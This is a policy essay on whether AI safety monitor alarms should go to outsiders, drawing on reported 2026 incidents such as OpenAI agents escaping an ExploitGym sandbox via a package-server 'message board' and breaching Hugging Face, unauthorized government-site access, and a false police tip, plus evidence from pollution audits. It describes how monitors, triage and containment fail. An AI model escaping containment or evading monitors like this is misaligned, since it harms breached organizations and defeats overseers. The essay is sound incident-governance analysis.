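# Sending AI safety alarms outside the company that runs the system

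## What an AI safety alarm is and where it can be sent

An AI safety alarm, or alert, is a signal that a monitor produces when an AI system does something that looks dangerous. The monitor can be a person who watches the system's actions, but at the leading AI companies it is usually software, and often another AI model. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the US Congress in October 2026 that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is so much data (reported in Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). An alarm comes before anyone has judged whether the monitor is right. It normally goes to the operator, the organization that runs the AI system when the alarm sounds, which is often also the company that built it. The operator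 then decides whether to tell anyone else.

Some alarms could instead go directly to an outside recipient, such as a regulator, an auditor or an independent safety team. This became a practical concern in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Johnson, many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened during the same months.

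### The path of one alarm

Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or browsing the web, is fixing a software bug overnight. It opens a file of passwords unrelated to the bug.

Whether anyone learns of this depends first on the monitors, which are usually layered. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones that use more compute to re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and others that periodically review the accumulated logs. If every layer gives the password file a low score, there is no alarm. If only the log review catches it, the alarm comes after the agent has finished.

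When an alarm sounds, it goes to an on-call engineer, who performs triage by sorting alarms by urgency and discarding the false ones. Most of these decisions to discard are presumably correct. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that large volumes of alerts heavily burden the people who check them, and that it may get harder to catch incidents without exhausting the staff as AI systems grow. An engineer who has closed forty harmless alerts in one shift may well close the next one out of habit, even if it is real.

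The incident lead then decides how severe the event is and whom else to involve. The lead can conclude that the agent had some reason to read the file, or that the fault lies in a badly configured test environment and belongs to another team. In either case, the company stops treating the alarm as a safety matter. The industry has no standard severity scale, so two companies can grade the same event differently.

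Executives rank above the lead. In October 2026, three US agencies issued guidance calling for them to take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Executives, usually with lawyers, also decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. They know best how disclosure would hurt the company, but often know about the event only from a summary.

An alarm sent outside the company may still have no effect, because the recipient may not read it or may lack the power to act on it. For example, the EU's AI Act gives a scientific panel of independent experts a role in supervising general-purpose models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel can raise concerns but cannot independently compel access or require action on its findings.

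Not all companies have this ladder, and their public documents are vague about it. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them. Four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) explicitly described a channel for escalation or whistleblowing, and five did not mention one. Internal practice may be better than the published policies. The company running a model also may not be the one that made it, and then it is unclear whose engineer should get the alarm. The US standards agency NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

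### Why an alarm is not yet an incident

"Incident" has no agreed meaning in AI. Some definitions require actual harm, while others include events that could have led to it. For AI agents the most useful definition so far comes from the October guidance, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document, defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or preserves human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. The event can occur in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. (The Trump administration's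 preferred term for AI is "super intelligence", so the full phrase is "SI control incident".)

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a clear example that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's live site and submitted that instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised. This differs from a conventional cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system or its data is the target, because the AI system was the source.

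The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, a limit that matters a good deal for alarms. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), or if someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. Those actions therefore do not count as the primary cause of a control incident, however much damage they do.

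The same federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead defines it as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Under that definition, the visa applications look like a near miss. Under the federal one, they are a full incident, because the model broke through its limits, whether or not anyone was harmed. The federal definition fits alarms from monitors better, because a monitor can observe an agent crossing a boundary but often cannot see the consequences.

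Even so, the monitor cannot determine whether a control incident has taken place. In the case of the password file, someone has to establish that the action was significant, that it broke a limit the operator had set, and that nobody had told the agent to do it. The last point may take investigation, since an agent following an attacker's planted instruction can leave much the same log as an agent acting unprompted. Under a rule that sends *control incidents* outside, nothing can be sent until someone, in practice the operator, has established all three. A rule that sends *alarms* outside can work at once, but the recipient will get prompt injections, harmless oddities and monitor errors along with the events that matter.

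Some incidents set off no alarm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Another Anthropic disclosure describes a false tip that one of the company's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Copying alarms to an outsider could have shortened the wait between detection and notice, but not the roughly two months before detection, unless a monitor had flagged the tip and nobody had looked.

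### Four routes for the message

Once an alarm exists, it can take four routes, which differ mainly in who is able to stop or delay it.

On the internal-only route, the alarm stays with the operator. The engineer, the lead and the executives can each stop it, and no outsider will know it existed.

A filed report is an account that someone at the operator writes and sends outside the company after internal review, either by choice or because the law requires it. Everyone who can stop an alarm on the internal route can also stop a filed report. Lawyers and executives can withhold the report or soften its wording, and the review takes time. Proposals for AI incident reporting mostly assume this route. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for instance, suggests combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and starting with a tightly defined set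 of harms to keep the reports consistent. Someone inside the company must still decide whether an event meets the definition.

*ClinGuard* (2026) describes a system for coordinating clinical care whose safety layer can automatically produce a safety-event report when it blocks or escalates a risky proposal. Sending that report to an outside body, after removing identifying details, is optional. Because the hospital would keep control over what it sends out, the design belongs with filed reports even though the system drafts the report.

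An automatic external alert reaches the recipient and the on-call engineer at the same moment, without anyone at the operator approving it, so it doesn't delay the internal response. The operator can still prevent the message, but only in advance and by cruder means. Its engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, narrow what it watches or let the connection lapse. The agent might also interfere, because the forwarding connection can be misconfigured, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

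In the remaining arrangement, the outsider hears first, for example because an independent team runs the monitor. That team does the triage and then informs the operator, so the outsider, rather than the operator, can stop or delay the message. Insiders cannot explain an alarm away before anyone else has seen it. But the operator, which is usually the only party that can shut the agent down, hears second. That seems a bad trade when an agent is copying passwords at that moment, though the order matters much less when a log review turns up something a week old.

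People can play a similar part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. If that access included the alarms, the evaluators could see them alongside the staff and speak about them without anyone's permission. *The Law of Stop* notes that the proposal is weak because the commitment would be voluntary and governed by a contract rather than a law.

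### What changes when a machine sends the message

Wei and Heim give the most complete account of the choices that any incident reporting system involves. They studied nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and identified seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable for them |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments |
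| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard (a condition that could cause harm), situation (a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do so), near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

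Proposals for AI often omit several of these dimensions. Of 30 articles and papers that Wei and Heim checked against the framework, only three covered all seven, and 18 did not address whether reporting would be mandatory.

Their framework assumes that a person or an organization learns of an event and then reports it. An automatic external alert has no such author, which changes several of the choices. Anonymity loses most of its purpose, because no employee chose to send the message and so none can suffer reprisals for it, although the attached logs may still identify users and staff. The sender also can't select the level of risk with any confidence, because the monitor fires before anyone knows whether the password file was a near miss or the beginning of real harm. The recipient therefore has to do its own triage before it can audit or penalize anyone.

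Enforcement changes the most when a duty to file reports becomes a duty to forward alarms. The duty to file applies each time a reportable event happens, and a regulator enforces it by looking for missing reports. Because the duty to forward alarms applies much earlier, an inspector would have to examine how the operator builds the monitor, sets its sensitivity and keeps the connection running.

The designer still chooses the type of incident and the policy goal, but the usual conflict between goals takes a different form. Wei and Heim observe that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering information if it can lead to fines. Fines do not deter software from sending an alert, but they may well deter the company that configures the software.

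Automatic alerts also differ from whistleblowing, in which an employee decides, often at personal risk, to tell outsiders about the employer's conduct. An automatic alert is about the AI system's conduct and is sent under a rule that everyone knew beforehand. The two are easy to confuse in European law, which already uses the word "alert" for something else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four channels by which outsiders can inform authorities under the AI Act: "qualified alerts" from the scientific panel, protected whistleblower reports, complaints from citizens and complaints from companies that build on someone else's model. All four, including qualified alerts, depend on a person deciding to write.

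### The case for outside routing and the case against it

Supporters of outside routing worry that insiders will suppress or misjudge alarms. Even well-meaning people can have reason to suppress one, because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the top reasons that individuals and companies give for not reporting. Misjudgment is even more ordinary, since a lead who knows a system well can usually think of an innocent explanation for what it did. A second reader with no stake in the product might catch either failure, if that reader understands the system well enough.

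The objections to sending alarms outside the company are that they could leak sensitive information and that too many could be false. An alarm about a password file may contain the passwords. Others will carry users' private data, details of unreleased models or descriptions of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and each new recipient is another place from which these can leak. If precision is low, meaning that only a small share of the alarms are real, the recipient will spend its time on false ones. It will also know less than the operator about what is normal for the system. Wei and Heim warn against setting reporting thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value overwhelm the reporting system.

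The most serious objection is that companies would monitor less. Wei and Heim cite work on cybersecurity suggesting that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation. A company that has to forward its alarms could similarly reduce its exposure by building monitors that raise fewer of them, which would also leave its own engineers with less information. Sending only the gravest alarms, without their sensitive contents, would reduce leaks and noise. It would do less to protect monitoring, because companies have the most reason to avoid generating those alarms.

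## AI alarms that stayed inside the company in 2026

The fullest public record of AI alarms that stayed inside a company is about OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's monitors and staff had detected related activity at least three times in the six and a half weeks before the break-in. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what its staff saw and did. The report is the company's account of its own failure, but OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the key findings, and METR investigated the models' behavior separately.

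### OpenAI's alarms before the Hugging Face breach

The breach began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have free access to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied them with software packages. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on this server, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

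Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not describe any response or say whether the team told the people who handle security incidents.

The next signal came on June 27, when a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep in the research environment, meaning that something was checking many machines for open network connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. Their diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

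OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have thought the activity looked normal because the test involved hacking. They may also not have known how far it had gone. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before and kept it for about a week.

Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity knocked the server out, and a second alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found an unauthorized user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server with several fixes over July 5 and 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The report does not identify who approved the restart.

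OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the message board existed, or grasp how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had found it again in June. That knowledge hadn't reached anyone senior enough to have considered it when deciding whether to restart the tests. The fixes suggest that OpenAI was treating the event as a software flaw rather than a pattern in its agents' behavior.

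On July 6, OpenAI told one outsider, JFrog, which makes the server software, about the vulnerability the agents had used. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws in each other's products, and OpenAI followed it within a day or so. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling an outsider that its agents were exploiting such flaws unprompted.

By July 8, agents were on the internet again. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no alarm of its own while this was happening. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

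At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened. The alert concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents were by then attacking too. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, the two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

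OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Could an outsider have judged the June 27 alert better?

The June 27 alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If an independent safety team had received a copy at the same moment, the team would have had ample time to review the alert.

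The copy would have reported a port sweep inside a research network, which is weak evidence by itself. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a recipient who knew about the test would have had little reason to object, and one who didn't would have had to ask OpenAI what was running. The insiders could examine the environment directly and got much further than an outsider with only the alert probably would have.

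If the responders' findings had gone out as well, an outside recipient would have had more to act on. OpenAI had designed the sandbox to keep each run isolated, but these agents were using shared infrastructure to reach past their own sandbox and communicate with other runs. A recipient could have asked whether the test permitted this without understanding the exploits. Under the federal guidance that came out in October, it looks like a control incident, or at least a near miss. An outsider with no stake in finishing the evaluation might also have found it easier to recommend a halt, though this is speculative because nothing OpenAI has published shows that pressure to finish the run influenced the decision.

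The most important evidence would probably have been what staff saw in May, when agents reached the internet without permission. Anyone who compared that with the June findings would have known that the containment had failed before. Someone who saw only the June findings could have thought the agents were testing limits that still held. It is not clear that the on-call staff knew about the May incident. An outside recipient would have known about it only if the arrangement covered employees' observations as well as software alerts, and if someone kept the two together.

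Even then, to be useful, the outsider would have had to recommend suspending every cyber evaluation of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion until someone could explain its behavior. Stopping only the run that set off the June alert would not have prevented the breach, because the agents that broke in belonged to later evaluation runs and got out through a different vulnerability from the ones OpenAI fixed on July 5 and 6. It also would not have changed the model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings out of bounds more and more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

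The July 5 alert would have supported that recommendation far better, because by then the responders had proof of a serious compromise. An outside recipient could have asked what had changed between July 5 and July 7 to make a restart safe, and the answer would have been a list of patches. Whether the recipient found that inadequate would again have depended on whether they knew about the message board.

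An outside desk could also have helped after the breach. From July 16 to July 20, Hugging Face was investigating an unknown attacker, while OpenAI had evidence of compromised systems that it had not yet connected to the announcement. Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Someone receiving reports from both companies might have matched them sooner, perhaps before the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

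These judgments all benefit from hindsight. In June nobody knew that, of all the port sweeps hacking tests produce, this one would be followed by a real break-in. OpenAI's report does not include the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, a recipient inclined to halt the June run would also have halted many harmless runs.

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, along with their actions. Before the incident, it had focused this monitoring more on internal coding work than on research runs. After testing the current version, OpenAI says it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but doesn't fully address the failure, because responders received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

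The change to the default decision may matter more than the earlier warning. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the paged teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The June 27 alert was not false, so the new rule would have called for a pause without any outsider's involvement. OpenAI's staff will still apply the rule and decide how much activity a pause covers.

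### How long the other cases took

Hoefer times the event, the detection and the notice separately. This is more useful than the single figure that press coverage of AI incidents tends to give for how late a company was, because a rule about where alarms go can shorten only the wait between detection and notice.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
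| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | About 8 days | About 1 day |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Up to 8 weeks | At least 4 weeks |
| Google: three companies | May | Probably late July | September 18, to the public | 2 to 3 months | Nearly 2 months |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | By October 9 | Unclear | Unclear |
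| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |

The Medicare case has the most precise dates because the Australian government tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. On June 18 in the United States (early on June 19 in Australia), it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

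Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for nearly two months. The company found it only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the case by August 12, but OpenAI waited until September 10 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and sent the message to an email address for public tips.

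The agency was not quick either. Its staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email was sent, so outside notice does not guarantee a fast response. If an outside body had needed the same five days to confirm OpenAI's findings of July 5, it would have finished at about the time the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. A dedicated channel with staff on call would presumably have been faster than a public inbox.

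In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized, writing that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization and that it "should have handled our response better." According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, the company said it had waited to complete its internal investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as reported by Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

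Google's case is harder to date. In May, Gemini models gained access to three companies' systems during a hacking test run by Irregular, an outside cybersecurity firm. The test was apparently misconfigured and let the models onto the open web, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, and the models reportedly took no information. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google confirmed the story in mid-September, so it presumably learned of the break-ins in late July. The three companies may have heard before the public did.

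Irregular, not Google, operated the system during the test, so a monitor's alert would naturally have gone to Irregular. Google, like other outsiders, would have had to wait to be told.

At Anthropic, most of the known delay came before the company detected the false homicide tip. The tip was sent on July 18, when the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model came across a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The police criticized Anthropic for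 taking two months, though 81 days passed between the tip and the notice.

Of the 20 visa applications, one was in May and 19 were in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The gap suggests that nobody had noticed the May application, or at least that nobody had fixed its cause. A monitor that caught it would have given Anthropic about three months to prevent the rest. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that these and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. It also wrote that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

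Anthropic has claimed to report incidents faster than its rival. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the same Australian inquiry that the company would have reported any breach of government websites "within a matter of days or sooner." When he testified, Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for roughly a week or more and had not yet told the police. The false tip was a different kind of incident from a break-in, and a week or two is still much better than the four weeks Australia waited. But the comparison shows that companies can use phrases like "a matter of days" loosely when no rule defines when the reporting period starts.

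In the cases with usable dates, companies usually took longer to detect the problem than to give notice of it afterward. Australia waited about 12 weeks for notice, and OpenAI itself did not know for up to eight of those weeks. If OpenAI had forwarded its finding immediately, Australia would have known around four weeks sooner.

### Four kinds of failure

Sending alarms outside the company would help with some of the failures in these cases much more than others. A company can fail to notice an event, notice it but misjudge it, understand it but disclose it late, or deliberately hide it. One incident may include several of these failures, as when OpenAI first missed the Medicare breach and then reported it late.

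The most common failure of 2026 was that incidents went unnoticed. This happened with the Medicare breach, the police tip and probably the visa applications, and with four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and at first found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed some runs that had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

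No rule about where to send alarms could have shortened those seven months, because in January there was no alarm to send. A regulator connected directly to every monitor at Anthropic would have received nothing, and might reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong. An outsider who only receives alerts cannot tell a well-behaved system from a poorly monitored one. Telling them apart requires other access, such as the right to examine which systems have monitors, plant test events, or search stored transcripts.

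The search that followed also shows why the monitors can't forward everything. Anthropic widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. A first-stage scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If every first-stage flag had gone to an outside desk as an alarm, the desk would have had to sort through millions to find four serious incidents.

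Outsiders helped detect incidents in 2026, though not by receiving alarms. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion from its own side before OpenAI did. Anthropic found the runs it had missed while preparing transcripts for METR. OpenAI found the Medicare case during its review after the Hugging Face breach. These cases each suggest that disclosure can improve monitoring, but none of them replaces a monitor that works in real time. Anthropic has since built one for its test environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A tool like this makes it practical to consider who else should get the alert.

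**Noticed but misjudged.** The evidence for this is strong, but it comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May, responders correctly traced the June alert, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding a compromised server. This could all happen without bad faith, because different people knew different parts of what had happened, and most of those parts had an innocent explanation in a hacking test. Sending alarms outside the company could help if the recipient gets enough context and keeps earlier signals on file. However, one well-documented case is thin support for a general rule, and this one is well documented partly because it ended so badly. Other companies may have misjudged alarms that led to nothing, and had no reason to write about them.

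OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach is the clearest example of a company knowing about a problem but disclosing it late, because OpenAI has admitted both the delay and the mistake. Google's silence toward the public is another example, though the affected companies may have known. Anthropic had the Philadelphia tip for a week or two, which is a mild case if it counts at all.

Sending alarms outside the company would most directly address late disclosure, because the company already has the information and only needs to pass it on. The rule would have to count findings from retrospective reviews as alarms, since OpenAI discovered the Medicare case in old records and a rule limited to live alerts would have missed it. It would also have to require notice before the investigation is complete, because waiting for a full account delayed notice to Australia by four weeks. It is doubtful that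 any law required the companies to report most of these events sooner.

No public evidence shows that a company deliberately hid any of these incidents. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks, but it has given an ordinary explanation, and a company trying to keep the breach secret would probably not have emailed the agency. Google's delay is consistent with several motives. It may have meant to tell the public later, thought it enough to deal with the three companies, or hoped that the matter would never come out. Proving concealment would take more specific evidence, such as a written decision to withhold the facts, a deleted record, or a false answer to someone who asked.

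The absence of such proof is only mildly reassuring. Nearly every case here is public because the company disclosed it, and an incident that a company kept hidden would not appear in the table. Investigators with legal powers may learn more. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

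## Evidence from other industries that insiders withhold bad readings

The AI cases of 2026 can't show how often companies withhold bad news. Pollution is easier to study, because a researcher can measure it again and compare the result with what insiders reported. Two large studies did this, one in China and one in the Indian state of Gujarat, and both found that reported pollution rose once insiders had less control over the figures.

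### Automatic air monitors in China

For years, city environmental bureaus in China collected their own air quality readings and submitted them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials had a reason to cheat because cleaner air had become a target that affected their promotions. They could leave out the worst hours and days or report a lower number. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined daily data from 2001 to 2010 on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across. About half the cities reported dubious levels around the cutoff for an official "blue-sky day".

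The central government then automated the network in waves, with deadlines in January 2013, January 2014 and November 2014, and stations began sending it their readings in real time. At existing stations, the PM10 instruments and measurement method stayed the same. Local officials lost most of their chance to alter a reading before the central government received it, which makes this a close parallel to an automatic external alert.

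Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 stations. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cutoff where the real quantity should change smoothly. In simplified form, they estimated:

reported PM10 = β × A + trend + weather + station + month + error

Here A is 0 before automation and 1 afterward. The trend depends on the number of days before or after the switch and can differ on the two sides. The station and month terms allow for places and seasons that are always dirtier. The term β is the size of the jump at the switch, which came to about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level after automation.

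The air could have become dirtier at that moment, so the researchers checked measurements that local officials did not control. Satellite readings of how much sunlight particles blocked showed no jump, and neither did pollution readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities. The weather did not change abruptly either.

In 84 of the cities, the switch to automated monitoring came on a January 1 deadline, in the winter months when Chinese pollution peaks, so a seasonal rise could be mistaken for an effect of the switch. To account for this, the researchers matched stations that switched on January 1, 2013 with the nearest stations that were still a year away from switching. Reported PM10 rose by roughly 24% to 32% at the automated stations relative to their neighbors and stayed higher for the rest of the year.

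The readings for other pollutants make cheating a more convincing explanation. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from underreporting anything else. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulfur dioxide did not change significantly.

Underreporting was common but far from universal. The jump was positive and statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine individually. It tended to be larger in poorer cities and in those where the air had actually been dirtier, but a measure of local corruption did not clearly predict it. These are only correlations, but they suggest that officials' incentives mattered more than their general honesty.

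The study has some limitations. Some cities suspended reporting while they installed new equipment, and 49 of them published no PM10 readings for more than two months before the switch. The satellite data are monthly and cover the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe. Automation also brought cross-checks between neighboring stations and stricter rules about missing hours, so Greenstone and colleagues could not isolate the effect of real-time transmission, though they found that the stricter rules alone could not have produced the jump.

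### Auditors that factories could not choose

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure their emissions and send a report to the state regulator. A plant that disliked its auditor's findings could hire a more lenient auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so presumably some auditors were not taking them all.

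In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's cooperation at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to these back-checks earned more.

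The researchers also back-checked some of the plants still using the old system to see how honest it had been. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously alike, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

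The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, which is useful when choosing auditors for AI companies.

Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations around six months after the last audits, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut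 off at least once as a punishment. If the recipient of AI alarms can't impose penalties, it should expect a smaller effect on behavior.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize that change. False reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

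### What companies leave out of their own reports

A filed report on an AI incident would be more like a company's account of an accident than a routine pollution reading. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had to write such an account in October 2023. On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

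Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second recording and let the "video speak for itself", expecting officials to ask about what they saw. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

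The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to file a written report within a day of learning of such a crash and another after ten days. Both of Cruise's reports also omitted the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, and Cruise did not file one that described it until November 3. Luu writes in notes on the law firm's findings that a paralegal checked for updates before submitting the ten-day report, but nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging. Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

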